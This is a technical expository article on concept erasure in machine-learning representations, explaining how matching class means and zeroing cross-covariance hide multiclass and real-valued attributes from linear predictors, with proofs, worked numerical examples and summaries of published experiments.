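# Erasing multiclass and continuous concepts by matching means

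## Background: erasing a two-class concept by making the averages equal

Concept erasure removes one chosen piece of information from the numbers that a machine-learning model computes for its inputs. A language model turns each word, sentence or document into a list of d numbers, often several hundred, called its representation. The model's later computations start from that list. Because the representation varies from input to input, it is modeled as a random vector, X. The attribute to remove is called the concept, Z, such as the gender of the person a biography describes or the language of a document.

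Researchers look for a concept with a probe, a simple predictor trained to guess Z from X. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, and it separated male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy. The task was easy because they had chosen the words by their position along the line from "she" to "he". An eraser is a map r(x) = Px + b that should make such a probe fail. Researchers use labelled examples to find the matrix P and vector b, then apply the same map to every new representation without needing its label.

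### What erasure is for

Much of the early work aimed at fairness, since an employer or lender may not want a classifier's decisions to depend on race, gender or age. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed keeping a trained network unchanged up to its last layer, erasing the attribute from the representation that enters that layer, and refitting only that layer. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) erased gender from representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between the genders in true positive rate (the share of a profession's members whom the classifier identifies correctly) fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158, so erasure does not by itself equalise error rates.

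Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept. A successful probe shows that the concept is present in the representation, but the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties such as part of speech and measured how the model's word predictions changed. They found that a probe can detect a property well even if the property doesn't matter for those predictions. If the erasure also removes other information, the experimenter may wrongly attribute the change to the erased concept.

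The third use is to clean up comparisons between texts. Someone who clusters senators' tweets together with summaries of congressional bills, hoping to group them by topic, will get clusters of tweets and clusters of bills instead. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, erased the source or the language from document vectors. In one multilingual search task, the share of queries that returned the right document first rose from 0.18 to 0.83. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, use the same labelled erasure as the reference for methods that must guess the source or language groups from the vectors alone. They also found that search and clustering can improve while traces of the source or language remain, so a good search score doesn't prove erasure.

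### What it means to hide a concept from linear predictors

The covariance of two quantities U and V is

Cov(U, V) = E[UV] − E[U]E[V],

where E stands for the average over the population. It is positive if U tends to be high where V is high and negative if U tends to be low there. If it is zero, the best straight line for predicting V from U is flat. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ collects the covariances of every coordinate of X with every coordinate of Z. When Z is a single number, 0 for one class and 1 for the other, the matrix has just one column.

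A linear predictor has the form η(x) = Wx + c. A loss function L(η, z) gives the penalty for predicting η when the truth is z. Convex losses are those for which the penalty at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of the two penalties; squared error, cross-entropy (the loss of logistic regression) and the hinge loss of support vector machines all qualify. A predictor that ignores x and always gives the same answer c can do no better than

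L_τ = inf_c E[L(c, Z)].

Under Belrose and colleagues' definition, X linearly guards Z if, for every nonnegative convex loss, no choice of W and c brings the expected loss below L_τ. The probe then predicts Z no better with the representation than without it.

Earlier definitions differ in what they measure. *Null It Out* required that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the most common class. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) measured how much access to X improves the best attainable cross-entropy, and counted the concept as guarded when the improvement stays below a small ε. Their definition agrees with the loss-based one for cross-entropy when ε can be arbitrarily small. The accuracy-based definition is a different condition, as a small example shows.

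### A worked example in two dimensions

Take six representations of two numbers each, three from class 0 and three from class 1.

| Class | Before | After deleting the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| 0 | (2, 2) | (0.32, −0.24) |
| 0 | (3, 4) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (4, 4) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| 1 | (4, 8) | (−1.28, 0.96) |
| 1 | (7, 6) | (1.60, −1.20) |

The class means are μ₀ = (2, 2) and μ₁ = (5, 6). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is w = (0.6, 0.8). To project out this direction, subtract from each point its component along w:

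Px = x − (x·w)w, or P = I − wwᵀ.

For the point (1, 0), x·w is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.64, −0.48). The other rows follow the same way. All six points now lie on one line through the origin, and both classes have the mean (0.32, −0.24). Adding the constant b = (3.18, 4.24) would move that shared mean to (3.5, 4), the overall mean of the original data, without changing any covariance.

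The average of any linear score s(x) = a·x + c over a class with mean μ is a·μ + c, because averaging commutes with linear maps. After the projection, the two class averages differ by a·P(μ₁ − μ₀), which is zero because P sends μ₁ − μ₀ to zero. The averages are therefore equal for every a and c, a property called statistical parity. For the score x₁ + x₂, the class averages were 4 and 11 before the edit, and both are 0.08 after it.

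Covariance tells the same story. If a fraction p of the examples belongs to class 1, then E[XZ] = pμ₁ and E[X]E[Z] = p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀), and subtracting gives

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

In the example, p is one half and the covariance is (0.75, 1), a quarter of the difference between the means. As long as both classes occur, the covariance is zero exactly when the means are equal. Belrose and colleagues proved that equal means are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness, including when there are more than two classes.

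After erasure, the six points lie along the remaining line. Measured in the direction (0.8, −0.6), class 0 sits at 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and class 1 at 0.8, −1.6 and 2. Assigning every point above position 1 to class 1 and the rest to class 0 gets four of the six right, where guessing gets three. Linear guardedness in the loss-based sense therefore ensures that fitting a linear predictor by minimising a convex loss gains nothing over a constant, but it does not hold every linear cut to chance accuracy.

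A nonlinear rule does still better. Because class 1 is more spread out, the rule "class 1 if the position is more than 1 away from 0.4" gets five of six right. Real data behave similarly. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 2020 method was applied to the GloVe vectors, a linear classifier could tell the two genders apart with only 49.3% accuracy, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

Two further limits concern how people use the edited vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that guardedness is an average over a whole dataset, so gender may be hidden across all biographies and still be readable among the nurses alone. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* shows that a two-way classifier on top of guarded vectors cannot, under certain assumptions, leak a two-class concept through its predicted labels, but a classifier with more labels can. For example, four clusters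 can sit in the four quadrants of a plane, with the concept's two values arranged so that their means coincide. A four-way classifier built from linear scores can then predict the quadrant, which reveals the concept. The scores themselves remain uninformative to a linear predictor, and the leak comes from the nonlinear step of picking the largest score.

### How the methods developed, 2020 to 2023

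Before 2020, researchers usually chose the direction by hand. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues built a "gender subspace" from differences such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that removing this subspace left much of the gender information in place.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, learns from data which directions to delete. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction or directions the classifier uses, and repeats until no new classifier succeeds. One round is seldom enough, as in the example of the six points. A support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes, separates them by the first coordinate alone, with its boundary at 3.5, so INLP deletes that coordinate. The second coordinate still differs between the classes, with values 0, 2, 4 for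 class 0 and 4, 6, 8 for class 1, and means 2 and 6. A second round would delete this coordinate too and leave nothing, whereas deleting the difference of means removed only one of the two dimensions.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, gave a general form of this objection for regression. Erasure requires removing the covariance direction, which usually differs from the best regression direction, so INLP may delete more dimensions than necessary. Their alternative, R-LACE, is a game in which one player chooses a linear predictor to minimise the loss and the other chooses k dimensions to delete to maximise it. For linear regression with a single target, deleting the covariance direction solves the game exactly. For classification, they use gradient steps on a relaxed version of the problem. This method has no proof of guardedness, though it came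 close to perfect erasure with a small edit in Belrose and colleagues' comparison on BERT.

Mean projection, the method used in the worked example, deletes the direction between the two class means. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* and found that one projection removed gender from GloVe embeddings as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. INLP scored better on a few word-similarity and bias tests, but adding random projections after the mean projection produced the same improvement, which suggests that INLP's extra rounds did little that was specific to gender. The paper measures erasure by how many mistakes the best linear classifier makes, and notes that by this measure a few outliers can weaken the method by moving a class mean away from most of its class. Using medians instead resists outliers but takes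 a lot of computation in high dimensions, and the paper recommends the mean. Under the loss-based definition, outliers don't affect the guarantee, which requires only that the class means be equal.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023; preprint 2022) presents spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL uses a singular value decomposition of Σ_XZ to find the directions in which X covaries most with Z, and deletes the top k of them, where the user chooses k. A two-class concept written as one number has only one such direction, and SAL is then the same as mean projection.

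LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) was published in 2023 with the proof that equal means are the right target. It makes the cross-covariance zero with the smallest mean squared change to the representations, using a formula rather than an iterative search. The proof also established which older methods guarantee linear guardedness. Mean projection does for two classes, and SAL does if k is large enough to cover every direction of covariance. No fixed number of INLP rounds guarantees it, and R-LACE does not guarantee it for classification.

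*Amnesic Probing* relied on INLP. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reran that kind of test with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. In two of three cases, random projections disturbed the model's main task more than INLP's targeted edit did, so it is hard to attribute INLP's effect to the concept. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE, which gave very similar results.

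### What two classes hide

With two classes there is one difference of means, and deleting its direction removes one dimension out of hundreds. Eighteen parts of speech have eighteen means, and making two of them equal leaves the others different. A real-valued attribute, such as a person's age or a document's date, may take a different value for every example, and then there are no classes to average over. So it is not obvious how to generalize "equal means" to multiclass and continuous concepts, or how many dimensions an eraser then has to delete.

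## Many classes: equal class means and zero cross-covariance

The two-class result extends directly to k classes when Z is a one-hot vector of k numbers, where Z_j is 1 if the example belongs to class j and 0 otherwise. In a three-class problem, a member of class 2 has the label (0, 1, 0). Let p_j be the share of examples in class j, μ_j the mean representation of that class, and μ the mean representation of all examples, which equals p₁μ₁ + … + p_kμ_k. Every p_j must be positive, since an empty class has no mean.

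### From covariances to class means

The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ now has d rows, one for each coordinate of the representation, and k columns, one for each class. The entry in row i and column j is

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = E[X_i Z_j] − E[X_i]E[Z_j].

The product X_i Z_j equals X_i for members of class j and 0 for every other example. Its average is therefore p_j E[X_i | Z = j], where Z = j is shorthand for "the example belongs to class j". The average of Z_j alone is p_j. Taking out the common factor gives

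Cov(X_i, Z_j) = p_j (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]).

Column j of Σ_XZ is thus p_j(μ_j − μ), the class's probability times the gap between its mean and the overall mean. Because p_j is positive, the column is zero exactly when μ_j = μ. The whole matrix is zero exactly when every class mean equals μ, that is, when all the class means are equal. *LEACE* proves the equivalence in this form. The two-class formula from the background section, p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), is a special case, since with two classes μ₁ − μ = (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

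The columns of the cross-covariance matrix always sum to zero because the weighted gaps p_j(μ_j − μ) cancel, so if k − 1 columns are zero, the last one is too. This depends on one-hot coding. If the classes were numbered 1, 2, 3 in a single column, the covariance could be zero even though the means differed.

### An example with three classes

In an example with three equally common classes, each representation has three numbers and the overall mean is (0, 0, 0), so each column of Σ_XZ is one third of the corresponding class's mean.

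| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean | (2, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) |
| Column of Σ_XZ | (2/3, 0, 0) | (−1/3, 1/3, 0) | (−1/3, −1/3, 0) |

Within every class, each coordinate has variance 1, coordinates 1 and 3 have covariance 0.5, and the other pairs have covariance 0. Over the whole population, the spread of the class means adds 2 to the variance of coordinate 1 and 2/3 to that of coordinate 2, so the three variances are 3, 5/3 and 1. The covariance between coordinates 1 and 3 is still 0.5.

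Coordinate 3 has the same mean in every class, so it has zero covariance with the label and is useless on its own. But the combination x₁ − 0.5x₃ has the same class means as x₁ and a within-class variance of 0.75 instead of 1, so it separates class 1 from the others more cleanly. A linear probe fitted to these data will therefore put weight on coordinate 3.

The example also shows how a partial edit can look complete. Deleting only coordinate 1 changes the class means to (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and the column for class 1 becomes zero. A linear probe for "class 1 or not" then gains nothing from the edited vectors. Someone who ran only that probe would count the erasure a success, although the means of classes 2 and 3 are still two units apart. Deleting only coordinate 2 merges those two means at (−1, 0, 0) but leaves the class 1 mean at (2, 0, 0). Because Σ_XZ has rank 2 here,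 deleting one coordinate is not enough, but deleting both moves all three means to the origin.

### Why equal means leave a linear predictor nothing to gain

The proof that equal means imply linear guardedness rests on Jensen's inequality. For a convex function f and a random vector U, the average of f(U) is at least as large as f at the average of U. Let η(x) = Wx + c be any linear predictor, with one output per class, and L any convex loss. Split the expected loss by class:

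E[L(WX + c, Z)] = Σ_j p_j E[L(WX + c, j) | Z = j].

Within class j the label is fixed, so the loss is a single convex function of the predictor's output, and Jensen's inequality applies. The average output in the class is Wμ_j + c, because averaging commutes with linear maps. Hence

E[L(WX + c, Z)] ≥ Σ_j p_j L(Wμ_j + c, j).

So moving every example to the mean of its class never raises a given predictor's expected loss. If all the class means equal μ, the right-hand side becomes Σ_j p_j L(Wμ + c, j), which is the expected loss of a predictor that answers Wμ + c for every input. No constant answer has an expected loss below L_τ, so neither does the linear predictor.

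The argument uses the linearity of the predictor and the convexity of the loss once each. It holds for classes of any shape and size, in any number of dimensions.

*LEACE* defines guardedness slightly differently, saying that X guards Z if no other random vector would leave the best available predictor with a higher loss. The two definitions are equivalent. A vector that is always zero forces every predictor to be constant, so the highest loss the best predictor can have is L_τ, and X reaches this loss exactly when no predictor improves on a constant.

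### Why guardedness requires equal means

To prove the converse, it is enough to consider one loss, cross-entropy. It converts the k outputs η_i into probabilities with the softmax function, q_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j), and equals −log of the probability given to the true class. Its derivative with respect to η_i is q_i − Z_i.

The best constant predictor gives each class a probability equal to its share, q_i = p_i, by setting η_i = log p_i. Now let the weights W move away from zero and see whether the loss changes. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights that feed output i, taken at this constant predictor, is

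E[(p_i − Z_i)X] = p_iμ − p_iμ_i = −p_i(μ_i − μ).

This derivative is column i of Σ_XZ with the sign reversed. If the constant predictor is the best linear predictor, the derivative must be zero for every i, so every class mean equals μ. If some column is not zero, the derivative gives a direction in which the loss falls. In the three-class example, the constant predictor has a loss of log 3, about 1.10. Setting the weights to tΣ_XZᵀ for a small t > 0 lowers the loss by about (8/9)t, where 8/9 is the sum of the squared entries of Σ_XZ.

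The proof in *LEACE* covers a wider family of losses. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output for class i must be bounded. When the true class is not i, the derivative must also be nonzero and must not depend on which other class is the true one. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because a loss that is the same for every prediction is convex, and a constant predictor minimises it even when the class means differ.

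If the best linear predictor under cross-entropy does no better than always predicting the class shares, then the class means are equal, and no linear predictor can beat the best constant prediction under hinge loss, squared error or any other convex loss. A logistic regression probe fitted to the whole population is therefore a complete test for linear guardedness. A finite sample gives only estimates of the means, so an edit that makes them equal on the fitting data may leave small differences on new data.

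The background section showed that equal class means imply statistical parity, which means that every linear score has the same average in each class. The converse also holds, because each coordinate is itself a linear score, so parity makes the class means agree in every coordinate. In the example, the score x₁ + x₂ has averages of 2, 0 and −2 in the three classes. Deleting coordinates 1 and 2 makes all three averages 0.

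For one-hot labels, then, four conditions are equivalent:

- X linearly guards Z.
- All class means are equal.
- Σ_XZ is the zero matrix.
- Every linear score has the same average in every class.

### Average scores and hard decisions

Fairness researchers often use "statistical parity" to mean equal rates of decisions, such as the share of each group that a lender approves. Equal average scores are a weaker property, because a decision depends only on which side of a threshold a score falls. Accuracy also depends only on that. Its loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, which is not convex, so the step that uses Jensen's inequality fails.

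A threshold on the representation can classify most examples correctly even when the concept is linearly guarded. Suppose the representation is a single number and two classes are equally common. In class A, 99% of the examples are at −1 and 1% are at 99. In class B, 99% are at 1 and 1% are at −99. Both means are 0, so the covariance with the label is zero and the concept is linearly guarded, but a threshold at 0 still classifies 99% of all examples correctly.

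Minimising cross-entropy does not favour this cut. A constant guess has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. If the probe instead uses 0.1x as the log-odds of class B, the 99% of examples on the right side lower the average loss by 0.048, but the rare examples far out on the wrong side raise it by 0.092, giving a total of 0.737. A convex loss penalises a mistake more the further it is from the boundary, whereas accuracy counts all mistakes equally.

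Equal class means rule out perfect linear classification. If a linear classifier were always right, the score for class 1 would exceed the score for class 2 on every example in class 1, and therefore on average. In class 2 the order would be reversed. But the average scores in a class depend only on the class mean, so two classes with the same mean have the same average scores, and the order can't reverse. Any accuracy below 100% is still possible, as the example with 99% shows.

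When guardedness is only approximate, a classifier can still be perfectly accurate. In their paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues consider two balanced classes and a classifier that always gives the correct one a probability slightly above one half. If that probability is 0.51, the classifier is always right, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, only 0.02 below that of a constant guess. A low score on their information measure therefore does not bound accuracy, so they also define guardedness directly in terms of accuracy.

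### Leakage through a second classifier

A concept can leak from guarded vectors through a classifier with more than two labels, because picking the largest score is nonlinear. Earlier work assumed that a linear classifier on guarded vectors could not leak the concept, and made the same argument for the last layer of a language model, which computes a linear score for each word in the vocabulary.

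The four-quadrant construction of Ravfogel and colleagues shows how the leak happens. Put four equally large clusters at the corners of a square. The clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have Z = 1, and those at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) have Z = 0. Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so Z is linearly guarded. Now build a classifier with four labels, one for each quadrant, whose scores are x·θ₁ to x·θ₄ with

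θ₁ = α(1, 1), θ₂ = α(−1, 1), θ₃ = α(−1, −1), θ₄ = α(1, −1),

where α is a positive number. At the point (1, 1) the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. Label 1 wins for any α, and its softmax probability is 0.776 for α = 1 and 0.995 for α = 3. By symmetry every cluster gets the label of its own quadrant.

A second classifier sees only the predicted label, in one-hot coding. It gives labels 1 and 3 a weight of +1 and labels 2 and 4 a weight of −1, and it recovers Z without error. Each of the two classifiers is linear up to its last step. The same thing happens if the first classifier passes on its softmax probabilities instead of its chosen label. Adding the probabilities of labels 1 and 3 and subtracting those of 2 and 4 gives

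tanh(αx₁) · tanh(αx₂),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. This is a smoothed version of the product x₁x₂, which is positive in one class and negative in the other. The softmax step has computed a product that no linear function of x₁ and x₂ can provide.

The construction works for any number of regions. Suppose that several flat boundaries through the origin cut the space into regions, and that all points in a region share the same value of Z. The first classifier has one label per region. Each boundary has a perpendicular vector v, and v·x is positive on one side and negative on the other. A region's weight vector is the sum of these vectors, each with a plus sign if the region lies on the positive side of that boundary and a minus sign if it lies on the negative side. For a point x inside a region, every signed term v·x in that region's score is positive. Any other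 region has at least one sign reversed, so its score is lower. Scaling up the weights brings the probability of the right region as close to 1 as desired, and the second classifier then maps each region to its class. Real classes seldom fill whole regions like this, so the theorem describes how much can leak rather than how much usually does.

The predicted label depends only on the guarded vector, so it can't contain more statistical information about Z than the vector does. But guardedness restricts only what a linear predictor can extract, and a nonlinear step can increase that amount.

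A first classifier with only two labels is safer because a second classifier can only copy the label, reverse it, or ignore it and always give the same answer. Copying or reversing the label gives a single linear cut of the representation, and ignoring it gives a constant. So if no linear cut predicts Z better than chance, no such pair of classifiers does. With four labels, the second classifier can join opposite quadrants, which a single linear cut can't do.

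The proof by Ravfogel and colleagues assumes that predictors output only two probability values, δ and 1 − δ, so their loss depends only on their accuracy. Equal class means do not guarantee guardedness against these predictors, because a hard threshold can still separate classes whose means are equal. In the example with 99% accuracy, the means are equal, but a two-label classifier with a threshold at 0 reveals the class of nearly every data point.

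They also give a bound for the balanced case. Suppose each value of Z makes up half the data and no linear cut is right more than a share ½ + ε of the time. Then the rates at which a two-way linear classifier assigns a given label to the two groups differ by at most 2ε, so the differences for the two labels sum to at most 4ε. If the rates differed by more, guessing Z from the label would be right more than ½ + ε of the time, which contradicts the assumption. The bound holds even if, say, most of the nurses are women and most of the surgeons are men, as long as the dataset as a whole is balanced. Using it requires measuring the accuracy of the best cut, since matching the means does not control ε.

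Ravfogel and colleagues tested how much gender information leaks in practice. They used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT representations of biographies until linear classifiers came within 2% of the accuracy of always guessing the majority gender. They then trained a two-way classifier for each of 15 random pairs of professions. The predicted profession revealed far less about gender than the original representations did. A two-way classifier trained specifically to leak gender revealed somewhat more, a sign that the erasure did not generalize perfectly to new examples.

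With more labels, the protection broke down. The two stacked classifiers were trained together to predict gender, with between 2 and 64 labels in the middle, and 4 to 8 labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. The middle labels were whatever grouping best revealed gender, not professions. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can leak gender, but not how much an ordinary profession classifier with dozens of labels would leak.

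### Predictors that are not linear

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the Jensen argument to polynomial predictors. A polynomial predictor of degree N is a linear function of the coordinates and their products of up to N factors, including powers. If all classes have the same average for each coordinate and product, no such predictor beats a constant under any convex loss. For cross-entropy, this condition is also necessary. Linear guardedness is the case N = 1. In the four-quadrant data, the class means agree, but the average of x₁x₂ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, so a predictor of degree 2 separates them completely.

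In a milder version of the three-class example, the distributions are normal and the variance of coordinate 3 in class 1 is 4 instead of 1. The class means and Σ_XZ stay the same, so deleting coordinates 1 and 2 still gives linear guardedness. The remaining coordinate is more spread out in class 1. A classifier that guesses class 1 when this coordinate is more than 1.36 from zero, and class 2 otherwise, is right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for a blind guess. A linear classifier's region for each class is always convex, so it can assign only one of the two tails to class 1. With a cut at 1.36, it is right 39% of the time.

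If all three classes had shared the same variance, the remaining coordinate would have had the same normal distribution in each class, and no predictor could have used it to tell them apart. Mean matching works well when classes differ only in their means.

Matching means is much less effective on images. Quirke and Belrose applied LEACE directly to the pixel values of three labelled image datasets, then trained neural networks on the edited images. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, CIFARNet is a similar dataset from 2024, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers. After the edit, every class in a dataset has the same average image, but a person can still recognise what the pictures show.

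They measured difficulty by description length, the area under a curve that plots a network's cross-entropy loss on held-out images against the number of training images. A higher value means the network needs more examples, ends with a higher loss, or both. LEACE raised the description length and the final loss for every type of network on every dataset. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with each pixel value rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 before the edit.

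| Network | Original images | After LEACE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (plain fully connected network) | 7.14 ± 0.05 | 8.49 ± 0.10 | 19% |
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 5.62 ± 0.02 | 6.59 ± 0.28 | 17% |
| Swin V2 (transformer for images) | 8.18 ± 0.03 | 9.00 ± 0.13 | 10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 ± 0.09 | 5.20 ± 0.15 | 2% |

The increase for ConvNeXt V2 is within the reported variation, so on these images it learned about as well with equal class means as with different ones. The other networks had larger increases but still learned. Widening a network beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 neurons did not lower the description length on either the original or the edited images.

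The slowdown fits earlier evidence that neural networks learn differences in means and covariances early in training and more complicated patterns later. LEACE removes the differences in means, so the network has to rely on the rest from the start. Quirke and Belrose also adjusted the images by gradient descent until the class covariances nearly matched. That raised the MLP's description length to 10.02 but ConvNeXt V2's only to 5.37. ConvNeXt V2 may therefore rely mostly on patterns beyond means and covariances, although Quirke and Belrose suspect that some usable differences in covariance survived the adjustment.

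Hiding a concept from every predictor requires X and Z to be statistically independent. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compares this target with zero cross-covariance. The sum of squared entries of Σ_XZ, 8/9 in the three-class example, measures linear dependence and is zero exactly when no linear function of X covaries with any linear function of Z. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion replaces the linear functions with a large family of smooth nonlinear ones. If that family is rich enough, the criterion is zero only if X and Z are independent. No closed formula gives the best edit for this stricter target, so the paper's method trains a series of neural networks to approach it step by step.

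They count LEACE among the methods that fail against nonlinear predictors. They also point out that computing a fixed set of nonlinear features and linearly erasing the concept from them isn't enough, because this stops only predictors that are linear in those features.

*LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no tractable edit can hide a concept from all nonlinear predictors while leaving the rest of the representation intact. The reasoning is that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as finding it. In the worst case, the representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and nobody could locate it without breaking the encryption.

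## Real-valued attributes: what zero cross-covariance does and does not remove

An eraser can remove the covariance between a person's age and each coordinate of the representation, even though age has no classes whose means it could equalise. Section 4.3 of *LEACE* uses this to extend the method to a concept Z with arbitrary values in R^k, which may be single numbers or vectors. The eraser stays the same. Its matrix P must send every column of Σ_XZ to zero, and the formula for the smallest such edit does not require one-hot labels. The guarantee is weaker, though. With one-hot labels, zero cross-covariance ensures that no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor under any convex loss. For a real-valued concept, the paper claims this only for least-squares regression, which penalises the squared distance between prediction and truth.

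### The least-squares guarantee

Take a concept that is a single number, and let σ be the vector of its covariances with the coordinates of X. For given weights w, the predictor w·x + c does best with the c that makes its average prediction equal to E[Z]. Its mean squared error is then

Var(Z) − 2w·σ + Var(w·X).

If σ is zero, the middle term vanishes. The last term is a variance and can't be negative, so no weights bring the error below Var(Z). Zero weights give exactly that error, because the predictor then always outputs E[Z]. If σ is not zero, the weights w = tσ change the error by −2t|σ|² + t²Var(σ·X), which is negative for small positive t, so some linear predictor has lower error than the constant one. When Z is a vector, the squared error is a sum over its coordinates and each coordinate has its own weights, so the argument applies to each coordinate separately.

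In the regression game that Ravfogel and colleagues solved, the probe's error likewise ends at Var(Z), so erasure reduces the probe's R², the share of variance it explains, to 0. The columns of Z can hold any numbers; Kiepura and colleagues, for instance, fit LEACE to continuous coordinates along directions that an autoencoder has learned.

The argument carries over to a few other losses. Poisson regression, a common choice for counts such as the length of a text, uses the convex loss exp(η) − zη, up to a term that does not depend on the prediction η. At the constant prediction η = log E[Z], the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights is E[Z]E[X] − E[ZX], which is −σ. If σ is zero, the expected loss is already at its minimum because it is convex, so X does not help a Poisson probe. The argument works because the slope of the loss depends on the true value z only through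 a term proportional to z. Many convex losses lack this property, and zero covariance may not be enough for them.

### Zero covariance and mean independence

Let Z have a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the representation be

X = (Z, Z² − 1).

The first coordinate has covariance 1 with Z. The second has covariance E[Z³] − E[Z] = 0, because positive and negative values cancel. The column σ is therefore (1, 0), and LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero. It leaves the second unchanged because the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the edited vector is (0, Z² − 1).

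A least-squares linear probe for Z now does no better than predicting a constant, but a linear probe can still recover Z² exactly by adding 1 to the second coordinate. The edit has hidden only the sign of Z. If Z were a person's age in standard deviations from the average, the edited vector would no longer show whether the person is younger or older than average, but it would still show how far their age is from the average. A linear classifier with a cut at 0 would perfectly separate people within one standard deviation of the average from everyone else.

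Even when the target is Z itself, a linear predictor can beat the best constant under a different convex loss. Suppose the task is to estimate the 90th percentile of Z. The usual loss is 0.9 times the shortfall when the prediction is too low and 0.1 times the excess when it is too high. The best constant is 1.28, with an expected loss of 0.175. The predictor 1 + (Z² − 1)/2 is linear in the edited vector. It exceeds Z by (Z − 1)²/2, so it is never too low, and its expected loss is 0.1 × E[(Z − 1)²]/2 = 0.1. This is 43% lower than the best constant's loss, although the predictor's input has zero covariance with the concept.

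The Jensen argument of the previous section needs a stronger condition, mean independence, which requires

E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every value z.

Under this condition, the same argument holds with an average over the values of Z in place of the sum over classes, so no linear predictor outperforms a constant under any convex loss. The edited vector in the example fails the condition because its second coordinate has mean −1 when Z = 0, mean 0 when Z = 1, and mean 3 when Z = 2.

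Mean independence is equivalent to X having zero covariance with every function of Z, while the basic eraser ensures this only for Z itself. To see the equivalence, let m(z) = E[X | Z = z], the average representation at concept value z. For any function g, the covariance of X with g(Z) equals the covariance of m(Z) with g(Z). Under mean independence, m is constant, so all these covariances are zero. Conversely, if they are all zero, taking g to be any coordinate of m shows that the coordinate has zero variance and is therefore constant.

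If m is a straight line, m(z) = E[X] + v(z − E[Z]) for some vector v, then σ = Var(Z)v, so an eraser that sends σ to zero also makes the conditional mean the same for every value of Z. If X and Z are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. The risk therefore depends on how far m departs from a straight line, which a linear probe for Z can't detect.

A model may also recover an erased concept in later layers. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, erased one number from AION-1, a network trained on astronomical surveys. The number measures how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central aperture, which indicates how spread out the galaxy is. They applied rank-1 LEACE to the output of the first of twelve blocks. The erasure reduced a linear probe's R² from 0.903 to 0 on the output averaged over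 all tokens (the pieces into which the model splits its input). After the second block's attention step, a new probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

The least-squares guarantee applies to linear probes on the averaged output. The second block computes nonlinear functions of individual tokens, so it may draw on differences between tokens or on nonlinear traces of the concept. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The recovery did not fully replace what the edit removed. At the end of the encoder, the R² of a probe for redshift, a proxy for the galaxy's distance, fell by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels.

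### Ordered classes with numbers as labels

Star ratings and school grades are classes with an order, and it is tempting to number them and treat the number as a real-valued concept. This saves dimensions but changes what the eraser equalises. Take the three-class example of the previous section and code its equally common classes as 1, 2 and 3. The average code is 2, so class 2 has deviation 0 and drops out of the covariance:

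σ = (μ₃ − μ₁)/3 = (−1, −1/3, 0).

This vector lies along the direction (3, 1, 0). Orthogonal deletion subtracts from each mean its component along that direction.

| | Mean before | Multiple of (3, 1, 0) subtracted | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 0.6 | (0.2, −0.6, 0) |
| Class 2 | (−1, 1, 0) | −0.2 | (−0.4, 1.2, 0) |
| Class 3 | (−1, −1, 0) | −0.4 | (0.2, −0.6, 0) |

Classes 1 and 3 now coincide, but class 2 remains 1.90 units away, almost twice the standard deviation within a class. A linear regression that predicts the code from the edited vectors does no better than always predicting 2, but a linear probe for "class 2 or not" still works well.

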